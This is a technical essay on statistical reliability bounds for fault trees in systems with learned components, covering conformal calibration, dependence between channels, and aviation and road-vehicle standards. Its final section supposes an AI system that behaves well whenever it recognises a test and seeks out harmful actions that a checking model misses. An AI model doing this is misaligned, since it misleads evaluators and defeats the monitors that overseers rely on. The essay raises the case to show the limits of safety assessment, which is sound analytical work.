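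They express both parts in subjective logic, a calculus that separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After k failures in n trials, the opinion that the component works has

belief = (n − k)/(n + 2)

disbelief = k/(n + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(n + 2).

An opinion's belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. A base rate divides the uncertainty between success and failure. With the default base rate of one half, the expected failure probability after k failures in n trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the posterior mean from a uniform prior. If the base rate can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected failure probability runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2), which is Walley's interval with s = 2. An opinion is therefore a Bayesian estimate in a different notation, not a confidence bound.

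When the situation is uncertain, the update rule divides each failure among the possible situations in proportion to the system's belief in each. If the component fails when the system believes with probability 0.8 that the weather is clear and 0.2 that it is foggy, the rule assigns 0.8 of the failure to clear weather and 0.2 to fog. This does not account for the evidence a failure gives about the weather. If the detector misses 1 percent of people in clear air and 50 percent in fog, a miss makes fog about 93 percent likely, but the rule still assigns only 0.2 of the failure to fog. If the system's belief were always 0.8 and 0.2, both situations would end up with the same estimated miss rate, however different the true rates were.

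CUBICS combines the opinions for each situation into one figure for the component, weighting each opinion by how often its situation occurs. In a simulation with eight situations, 5,000 operating cycles and no prior information, the estimates approached the true failure rates but remained less certain for rare situations.

Herd and colleagues then tested a real detector, YOLOv12-Large, on 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They counted each labelled person as one trial. Converted from detection rates to miss rates, their results include:

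| Situation | People | Missed | Expected miss rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 24,650 | 8,549 | 34.7% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 157 | 41.9% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 75.0% | 0.083 |

Few of the people appear in fog, so the poor result there has little effect on the pooled rate. An analyst who used that rate for the cut set {fog at dawn or dusk, miss} would understate the observed probability by a factor of 2.2.

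Herd and colleagues put this situation among those that need more testing before deployment, but the data already support a harsher conclusion. With 17 misses among 22 people, the 90 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate is 58 to 91 percent, far above the pooled rate. This interval treats the 22 people as independent trials, so the evidence is weaker if they come from a handful of images.

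The weighted estimate for the whole component has the same expected miss rate as the pooled estimate but about 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that the pooled estimate is overconfident. Part of the increase, however, comes from giving each situation its own two imaginary observations. Splitting the data into 15 situations therefore multiplies the average uncertainty by about 15, even if the detector works equally well in all of them.

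Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changes the estimate for clear days, but in fog it lowers the expected miss rate from 78 to 72 percent. Labelling errors have a larger effect. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some of the clear-day evidence to other situations. By their formula, wrongly adding 1 percent of the clear-day evidence to the evidence from the 22 people in fog lowers the expected miss rate there from 75 to 49 percent. The uncertainty also falls, from 0.083 to 0.030, even though the estimate is less accurate.

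They acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night, and that the method never discounts old evidence, even if the detector's performance has changed. A realistic list of conditions would also produce far too many situations.

CUBICS gives an error rate under a given condition, the kind of number needed to calculate a cut set's probability, but only for one component at a time. Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts across components to future work, so the method doesn't yet give the probability that a camera and a lidar both miss someone in fog.

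### From images to encounters

Each trial in that experiment was a labelled person in a single image, but the robot's tree uses probabilities per encounter. Suppose the camera takes ten images of a person before it is too late to brake, and misses people in 5 percent of images on average. The probability of failure per encounter depends on what counts as a failure and on how strongly successive images are related.

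Let p be the miss rate per image and r the correlation between one image and the next. After a miss, the chance of missing the person again is p + r(1 − p). If only the previous image matters, the probability of missing the person in all ten is

p × (p + r(1 − p))^9.

If a single miss is enough to cause a failure, the probability is instead

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − p(1 − r))^9.

For p = 0.05, these formulas give:

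| r | All ten images missed | At least one image missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first column applies if the robot brakes after any detection, and treating the images as independent is then far too optimistic. Assuming independence is cautious if a single miss makes the robot fail, perhaps because its software then stops tracking the person.

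Even with a measured r, the formula can greatly underestimate the chance of repeated misses. Suppose the camera can never detect a particular 1 percent of people, and misses everyone else in 4 percent of images, independently from one image to the next. The overall miss rate is again about 5 percent, and r is only 0.19. The formula then puts the chance of ten misses in a row at about 1 in 10 million, but the true figure is 1 in 100, because the camera misses that 1 percent of people every time.

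Making the encounter the unit from the start is safer. In a test, the maker counts encounters in which the camera never detected the person. In conformal calibration, the developer can treat the ten images like the paired detectors and use only the lowest score from each encounter. The sample size is then the number of encounters, so extra images of the same person don't increase it.

### From encounters to hours

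Safety targets are often rates per hour. The expected number of hazards per hour is the number of encounters per hour times P(T). If the robot meets 12 people an hour and P(T) is at most 0.0010, the expected number of hazards is at most 0.012 per hour, or one failure to stop in about 83 hours.

This expected number doesn't depend on whether failures come in groups, but the chance of at least one failure does. Over an eight-hour shift, the upper limit on the expected number is 0.096. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is at most about 9.2 percent, and if several tend to happen together, it is lower. Whether or not failures are independent, the chance can't exceed 9.6 percent.

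Only one factor in a cut set may be a rate, because multiplying two hourly rates gives a number per hour squared. The other factors have to be probabilities for the same occasion. For the camera, P(dark) is therefore the share of encounters that happen in the dark, not the share of hours that are dark. A warehouse may be dark for 30 percent of the robot's working hours, but if few people are there then, perhaps only 5 percent of encounters happen in the dark.

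### When the mix of situations changes

Suppose the maker calibrated the camera when 5 percent of encounters happened in the dark, and the customer then adds a night shift that raises that share to 20 percent. In the worst case allowed by the 1 percent guarantee, the camera misses 20 percent of people in the dark and nobody in the light. Its overall miss rate is now 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent.

The likelihood ratio v is how many times as common an input is in use as in calibration. Here it is 4 for dark encounters and 0.84 for the rest. In general, if v never exceeds B, the miss rate in use is at most B times the miss rate in calibration, because each kind of miss becomes at most B times as common.

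Separate thresholds for dark and light encounters avoid this problem. If the miss rate is at most 1 percent in each group, it is at most 1 percent in any mix of the two.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles changes that don't divide into a few groups. It weights each calibration score by v before setting the threshold, which restores the average guarantee for the new mix. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), this works only if the relation between inputs and true answers stays the same and the developer knows v or estimates it very accurately. The guarantee is still an average, so it doesn't limit the miss rate in the dark. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) makes the same point about weighting in general.

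A bound for the installed threshold requires more data than before. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) keeps each calibration example with probability v/B. Of the robot's 1,000 examples, it would keep all 50 dark ones and about 200 of the other 950. These roughly 250 examples have the new mix, so the ordinary binomial bound applies to them.

Discarding three quarters of the data can be wasteful. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) keeps every example and bounds the miss rate of the weighted threshold directly. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05 percent of the calibration data to 1 percent of cases in use, so B is about 21. Discarding examples would leave about a twenty-first of them, but the paper's main bound, with a target miss rate of 5 percent, is about as tight as if a fifth remained. Such bounds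 still need a lot of data. For B = 4, a 5 percent target and 95 percent confidence, a simpler version of the bound becomes useful only at about 1,100 examples.

None of this helps with conditions that were absent from the calibration data, such as a new uniform that the camera can't recognise. The likelihood ratio is infinite there, and there are no scores to weight. If the analyst can put an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new conditions (the largest change in the probability of any event), the miss rate can rise by at most that bound. This bound is usually too loose to be useful for small probabilities. For the night shift the distance is 0.15, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 16 percent instead of 4 percent.

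### Adaptive thresholds

Adaptive methods make no assumption about how conditions change. They adjust the threshold during operation. In the method of Gibbs and Candès, the system uses a working error rate α_t in place of the fixed target α and updates it after each prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. After a miss, α_t falls and the prediction sets grow. If α_t drops below zero, the set includes every answer, so another miss is impossible until α_t recovers.

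This puts a floor of −γ under α_t. Adding up all the updates then shows that, if α_t starts at α, the number of misses in the first T predictions is at most

α × T + (α + γ)/γ.

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, the number of misses in T predictions is at most 0.01T + 3. They state a two-sided version, in which the observed miss rate after T predictions is within 199/T of 0.01. Both bounds hold for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary.

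The guarantee is strong, but it doesn't give a probability per demand. Suppose the robot encounters people 2,000 times in good light without a miss. Each encounter raises α_t by 0.00005, so α_t climbs from 0.01 to 0.11. If the lights then go out, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00495, so the camera can miss the next 23 people in a row before α_t falls below zero. The overall miss rate is 23 in 2,023, or 1.1 percent, and the guarantee has held throughout. But the relevant rate for the cut set {dark, miss} is the miss rate in the dark, which was 100 percent.

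Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can exactly meet its target error rate in the long run even if every prediction set is either empty or contains all possible answers. For example, a robot that brakes for everything in 99 encounters with people and ignores everything in the hundredth has a miss rate of 1 percent, but it gives the person in the hundredth encounter no protection.

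Enforcing the average can make individual predictions worse even when conditions don't change. If each of 10,000 independent encounters has a 1 percent chance of a miss, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 10. The adaptive rule allows only 3 more misses than expected, so it has to vary the chance of a miss based on earlier outcomes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a method can force the observed error rate towards its target as fast as 1/√T and still match split conformal prediction's rate of accuracy on stable data. If it forces faster convergence, as a constant step size does, its error rate at individual moments must be less accurate.

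*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but these limit the error probability at individual moments only if that probability changes smoothly with the threshold. Liang and colleagues restart calibration when recent errors suggest a change. For T independent observations with N abrupt changes, they bound the average gap between the actual and intended error rates at roughly √((N + 1)/T). With ten changes in 100,000 encounters, this is about 0.01 before constant and logarithmic factors, which is already as large as the miss rate the robot's maker wants to guarantee.

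All these methods also require feedback on whether each prediction was right. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses Gibbs and Candès's method to warn when a car is about to hit a fixed or moving obstacle, and assumes that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. Its guarantee is an average over time steps, whereas a fault tree would need the probability of a missed warning when a collision is coming. A robot that overlooks a person in a corridor may get no feedback until it hits someone. The adaptive rule would then lower α_t only after the hazard in the tree had occurred.

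## How strong a system-level claim can such a tree support?

Suppose the calibration encounters resemble those in use and each encounter counts once. The robot's maker calibrates the camera and the lidar separately, each on its own set of 999 people, with α = 0.01. Each detector's miss rate then has a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0157. The brake's failure rate has a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0010 after 3,000 tests without a failure.

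If the detectors miss people independently, the limit on P(T) is

0.0010 + 0.0157 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.0012.

If the two components' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the correlated AND gate gives a probability of 0.0049 that both miss. If nothing is known about the dependence, that probability could be as high as 0.0157.

| Detectors' misses | Limit on P(T) | Failures to stop | Brake's share of the limit |
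|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0012 | 1 in 800 | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.0059 | 1 in 170 | 17% |
| Dependence unknown | 0.017 | 1 in 60 | 6% |

Each row combines three 95 percent bounds, so the joint confidence is at least 85 percent. The assumption about dependence changes the limit by a factor of 13, whereas raising the guaranteed joint confidence to 95 percent increases the three limits by only 15 to 35 percent.

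The guarantee for the bottom row is also stronger than it looks. A double miss can't be more likely than a miss by the better detector, so the limit of 0.0157 is too low only if both calibrations were unlucky. With separate calibration sets, that happens one time in 400, and the limit of 0.017 holds with almost 95 percent confidence.

The most useful extra data depend on what the maker is willing to assume:

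| Extra data | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | 0.0059 | 0.017 |
| 9,999 calibration people per detector | 0.0011 | 0.0046 | 0.013 |
| 30,000 brake tests, no failures | 0.0003 | 0.0050 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 paired detector tests, one double miss | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

More brake tests help a lot if the detectors are independent and hardly at all otherwise. Paired tests give the same limit in every column because they measure double misses directly. (The maker could also do without the tree and calibrate the loss of the complete robot, but that takes staged encounters with the whole machine.)

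### Three million trials, or 3,000 per channel

One failure in 800 encounters is far too many for most hazards. The maker needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure probability is at most one in a million.

A fault tree seems to reduce the number of trials needed from 3 million to a few thousand. If the hazard requires two channels to fail together, the maker can test each channel separately. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a channel fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. If the channels are independent, multiplying their two bounds gives a joint failure probability of at most one in a million, but the two 95 percent bounds together guarantee only 90 percent confidence. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,700 trials per channel with the Bonferroni method, or about 2,000 by multiplying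 c-boxes.

The tree reduces the testing needed only because it multiplies the channels' failure probabilities, which assumes that the channels fail independently. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, a correlation of 0.001 between their failures doubles the probability of a joint failure, and a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by 11. To rule out the doubling, the maker would need about 1.5 million paired trials without a joint failure.

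### The objection to multiplying

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much the assumption of independent failures can change a system's estimated failure probability. They take three versions of a control program that vote on every output, so the system fails when at least two are wrong. Each version is wrong once in a million executions, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is 0.00000001. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to about 0.01, which is a million times the probability under independence.

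A long test can easily miss the difference. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An analyst who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

Testing the complete system doesn't solve the problem either. A failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

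Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For someone with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing. Supporting a claim of a billion-hour median time to failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

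Littlewood and Strigini also consider the developer's record. If all n products built with a development method have succeeded, a uniform prior gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. The same problem affects a developer who points to earlier projects in which separate versions rarely failed together. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement.

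None of this makes the targets unreasonable. For a critical system on an airliner, a rate of one failure in a billion hours means about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Stricter targets are harder to demonstrate, but ordinary testing can demonstrate a target of one in 1,000.

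### Diverse channels, prior evidence and operating experience

One reply is to make the channels as different as possible. The experiments with separately written programs support this only in part, because diversity reduced failures by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

A stronger version of the reply uses a second channel that is simple enough to have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recommend separating this "probability of perfection" from a failure rate, and mention its use for systems with two unlike channels. Suppose the robot's learned detectors together miss one person in 1,000, and a hard-wired proximity switch also cuts the motor. If the switch's design has a 1 percent probability of containing any fault, then

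P(both channels fail) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Multiplying is legitimate here because whether the design has a fault doesn't depend on which person the robot meets, or on how hard that person is for the detectors to see. Hardware breakdowns still need their own basic events. The 1 percent is a degree of belief and can't be derived from failure counts. A learned detector can't serve as the possibly perfect channel, because its developer already knows that it makes mistakes.

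Another reply is to count what the assessor knew before the test, but in a cautious way. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without a full prior distribution. As Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, describes it, the assessor states only a prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most some value ε, and a floor below which it can't lie. The method then uses whichever prior fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the claim. This worst prior puts all its weight on two points. After N trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most L, where L is larger than ε, is

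θ(1 − ε)^N / (θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^N).

If L is one in a million and ε is one in 10 million, an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence in ε reaches 95 percent confidence in L after about 830,000 failure-free trials. One who starts with 50 percent confidence needs about 3.3 million, which is more than Clopper and Pearson's formula, which uses no prior, requires. Prior confidence therefore saves trials only when it is strong, and strong confidence needs its own evidence. The saving is also easily lost, because with a floor of one in a billion on the failure probability, a single failure in the first assessor's 830,000 trials cuts the confidence in L from 95 percent to about 2 percent.

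Popov objects that the method uses one overall accident probability, which hides differences between, say, quiet motorways and city traffic. Popov's alternative gives each operating condition its own accident probability and treats the future mix of conditions as uncertain. In some constructed examples, accident-free test driving raises the predicted risk. This can happen if difficult conditions turn out to be more common during the test than the assessor expected.

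Operating experience supplies far more data than any test. If 10,000 robots each meet 12 people an hour for 2,000 hours a year, the fleet has 240 million encounters a year and reaches 3 million in under five days. But the people in those encounters bear the risk that the test was supposed to measure. The maker also has to notice every failure and keep the detectors unchanged, because a retrained detector is a new component. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

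They therefore suggested accepting less strict requirements for some systems early in their service, as an open political decision about acceptable risk. In 2011, they denied having set a universal limit such as one in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the software that judged the results could be trusted.

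### Aviation

In civil aviation, safety engineers give each failure condition a maximum probability per flight hour that depends on its severity. Only hardware gets numerical targets. Conventional software has no failure probability, and its developers instead follow a process whose strictness depends on the severity of a failure. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, find that current aviation standards don't directly fit machine learning, because data specify a learned component's behaviour and engineers can't verify that behaviour by inspecting the component's logic.

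The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, studied how a neural network might fit into such an assessment. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covers a camera system that looks for other aircraft. An unannounced loss of this function while another aircraft is a threat counts as hazardous if the system advises a pilot, and as catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself.

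The statistical guarantee in the report limits the network's average error to the error seen in development plus a margin that shrinks with more data. Cima and colleagues point out that a good average can hide weak performance in some conditions, where errors on successive images may come in runs. They ask for a separate estimate of how often the monitor for unfamiliar inputs misses one, a failure that would be another basic event in a tree.

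The report also gives reasons to doubt that a simple monitor can protect a complex network. The monitor may have to be as complex as the network to recognise danger, and even a perfect monitor only detects failures without making the network do its job. The published version omits the fault tree analysis and the calculation for the network and its tracking software for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how the average guarantee became a basic event probability.

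*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) includes such a calculation for a less critical system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to look for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and it warns the crew. Pai departs from normal practice by giving the learned component its own basic event in the fault tree, and derives a limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation for this event from the target for the whole system.

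The component sees 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in at least 7. If p is the miss rate per image and the images are independent, the probability of this is

the sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches 0.0002 at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A very strict limit on the system thus becomes an easy one for the network.

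Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, because they show the same scene a fraction of a second apart, but argues that the binomial model only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences. But as with the robot's camera, a few cases that the network never detects can account for most of the failures. If it never detects 5 percent of signs, perhaps because of glare, and misses the others in 5 percent of images, its average miss rate is just under 0.1, yet the component fails in at least 5 percent of taxi operations, 250 times the limit.

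Pai also calculates from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai calls pessimistic, that 26,393 independent images would keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one with probability at least 0.999. But the number of taxi operations matters more than the number of images. Verifying the limit of 0.0002 directly, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 15,000 operations in which a sign is present and no failure occurs.

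A figure per flight hour also requires converting from failures per output, because a network may produce many outputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system processing 10 inputs a second can fail on only about 3 in a million billion of them if its failure probability for a 10-hour flight is to be one in a billion. This conversion remains unfinished for learned components. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes limits on how often a network's error exceeds a threshold, and lists a failure probability per flight hour as future work. EASA has set objectives for developing learned components, but according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet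 them.

### Road vehicles and functional-safety standards

Some developers of autonomous vehicles compute hazard probabilities from fault trees. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes replacing the single failure probability for each basic event with a histogram. The histograms come from road and simulator data, such as the time between violations of a safety limit. A Monte Carlo program draws values from them and passes them up the tree. Engineers then compare the results for simulated and real driving and look for the causes of the largest differences.

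This captures how much a component's performance varies, but not the sampling uncertainty. A histogram of three observed failures may have the same shape as one of a hundred, and an event that nobody has observed has no histogram. A developer would need to add a c-box or a similar bound for each failure rate. The proposal's AND gate also just multiplies probabilities, so the tree has to represent dependence in some other way.

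Functional-safety standards set lower confidence levels for failure data than statisticians usually choose. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires at least 70 percent confidence for hardware failure rates. Under an alternative route, it requires more than 90 percent confidence that the complete safety function meets its target. Under an annex on software with a record of use, a developer needs 30 million failure-free hours to claim fewer than one failure in 10 million hours with 95 percent confidence, or 46 million for 99 percent.

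Confidence in a system-level bound can be lower than confidence in the component bounds behind it. At 70 percent confidence, the robot's brake would get a bound of 0.0004 instead of 0.0010. But if the maker combined three 70 percent bounds from independent records, the guaranteed joint confidence would be 34 percent. The true confidence may well be higher, but the maker would have to show this by another method, such as Buehler's. The 90 percent rule avoids this problem because it applies to the system-level result.

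Many developers skip this calculation for software and follow the practices that IEC 61508 recommends for the required level of safety. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still couldn't agree on what reliability a developer may claim from following these practices.

### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI system has no single function and no natural demand, so analysts start from a particular harm and break it into steps. The nonprofit SaferAI published nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Human experts and language models standing in for them estimated how an AI system's benchmark scores would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates.

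These models carry uncertainty through to the result, but mainly the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities rather than the sampling error of a failure count. They could also include sampling error. If an AI system solves 20 of 40 benchmark tasks, the 90 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 0.36 to 0.64. In each round, the program could draw a success rate from the c-box for this record, then apply an expert's judgement of what that rate means for a real attack. More tasks would narrow the c-box but wouldn't make the expert's judgement more reliable.

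Dependence between the estimates may be the larger problem. A successful attack needs every step to succeed, so an AND gate joins the steps, and an expert who underrates the AI system on one step will probably underrate it on the others. If the true chance of success is 0.5 at each of five steps and the expert puts it at 0.3, the estimate for the whole attack is too low by a factor of about 13. A program that draws each step's error independently would give such a consistent mistake a low probability.

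### Causes missing from the tree

These limits apply only to the causes that the analyst put in the tree. The true probability of the hazard can be as high as the tree's limit plus the probability of the causes left out, which the tree does not estimate.

Pai deliberately leaves logic errors in conventional software out of the tree, as aviation practice recommends, and assumes that the camera works, that no data get corrupted and that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Some omissions are mistakes. Pai found that an earlier assessment of the same system had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, which overlooks cases where all the equipment works but no alert appears. Edge Case Research also warns that its trees may omit unknown triggering conditions.

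Tests of the complete system cover some of the causes of failure that the analyst forgot. Suppose the robot's tree gives an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of failure per encounter, but the control computer freezes once in 10,000 encounters, which the analyst never considered. The limit is then about 100 times too low. Three thousand trials of the whole robot would have only a 26 percent chance of revealing the fault. Still, if those trials resemble real use and produce no failure, they put a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 0.0010 on the probability of failure from all causes together, listed or not. Any claim below that bound depends on the tree being complete. Decades of accident reports help to show this for a brake, but a new kind of learned component may have no such record.

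A component that can act strategically makes even the whole-system test unreliable. Suppose an AI system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. Let f be its rate of harmful actions in use and m the share of tests that it mistakes for real use. Tests then show harmful actions at a rate of m × f. After 3,000 tests without one, the analyst can conclude only that

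f ≤ 0.0010/m.

If the system mistakes 1 test in 100 for real use, its rate of harmful actions could be as high as 10 percent. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on that rate. The analyst would have to measure m, the fraction of tests mistaken for real use, separately, and a system that conceals its behaviour might also conceal that it recognises tests.

Such a system also changes the AND gate above it. Suppose a second model checks every action and misses 1 percent of the harmful ones in tests. That figure is an average over the harmful actions the testers thought of. If the first system can find the kinds of action the checker misses, the checker may fail every time it is needed. The safe estimate of the probability that both fail is then the probability that the first system takes a harmful action, as if there were no checker.

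A safeguard that the system can't influence still counts in the tree. Suppose a mechanical limiter keeps the robot too slow to injure anyone, and fails on 1 occasion in 1,000. Even if the AI system can tell when the limiter has failed and always acts at that moment, the probability of a fast collision is at most 1 in 1,000, by the Fréchet bound.
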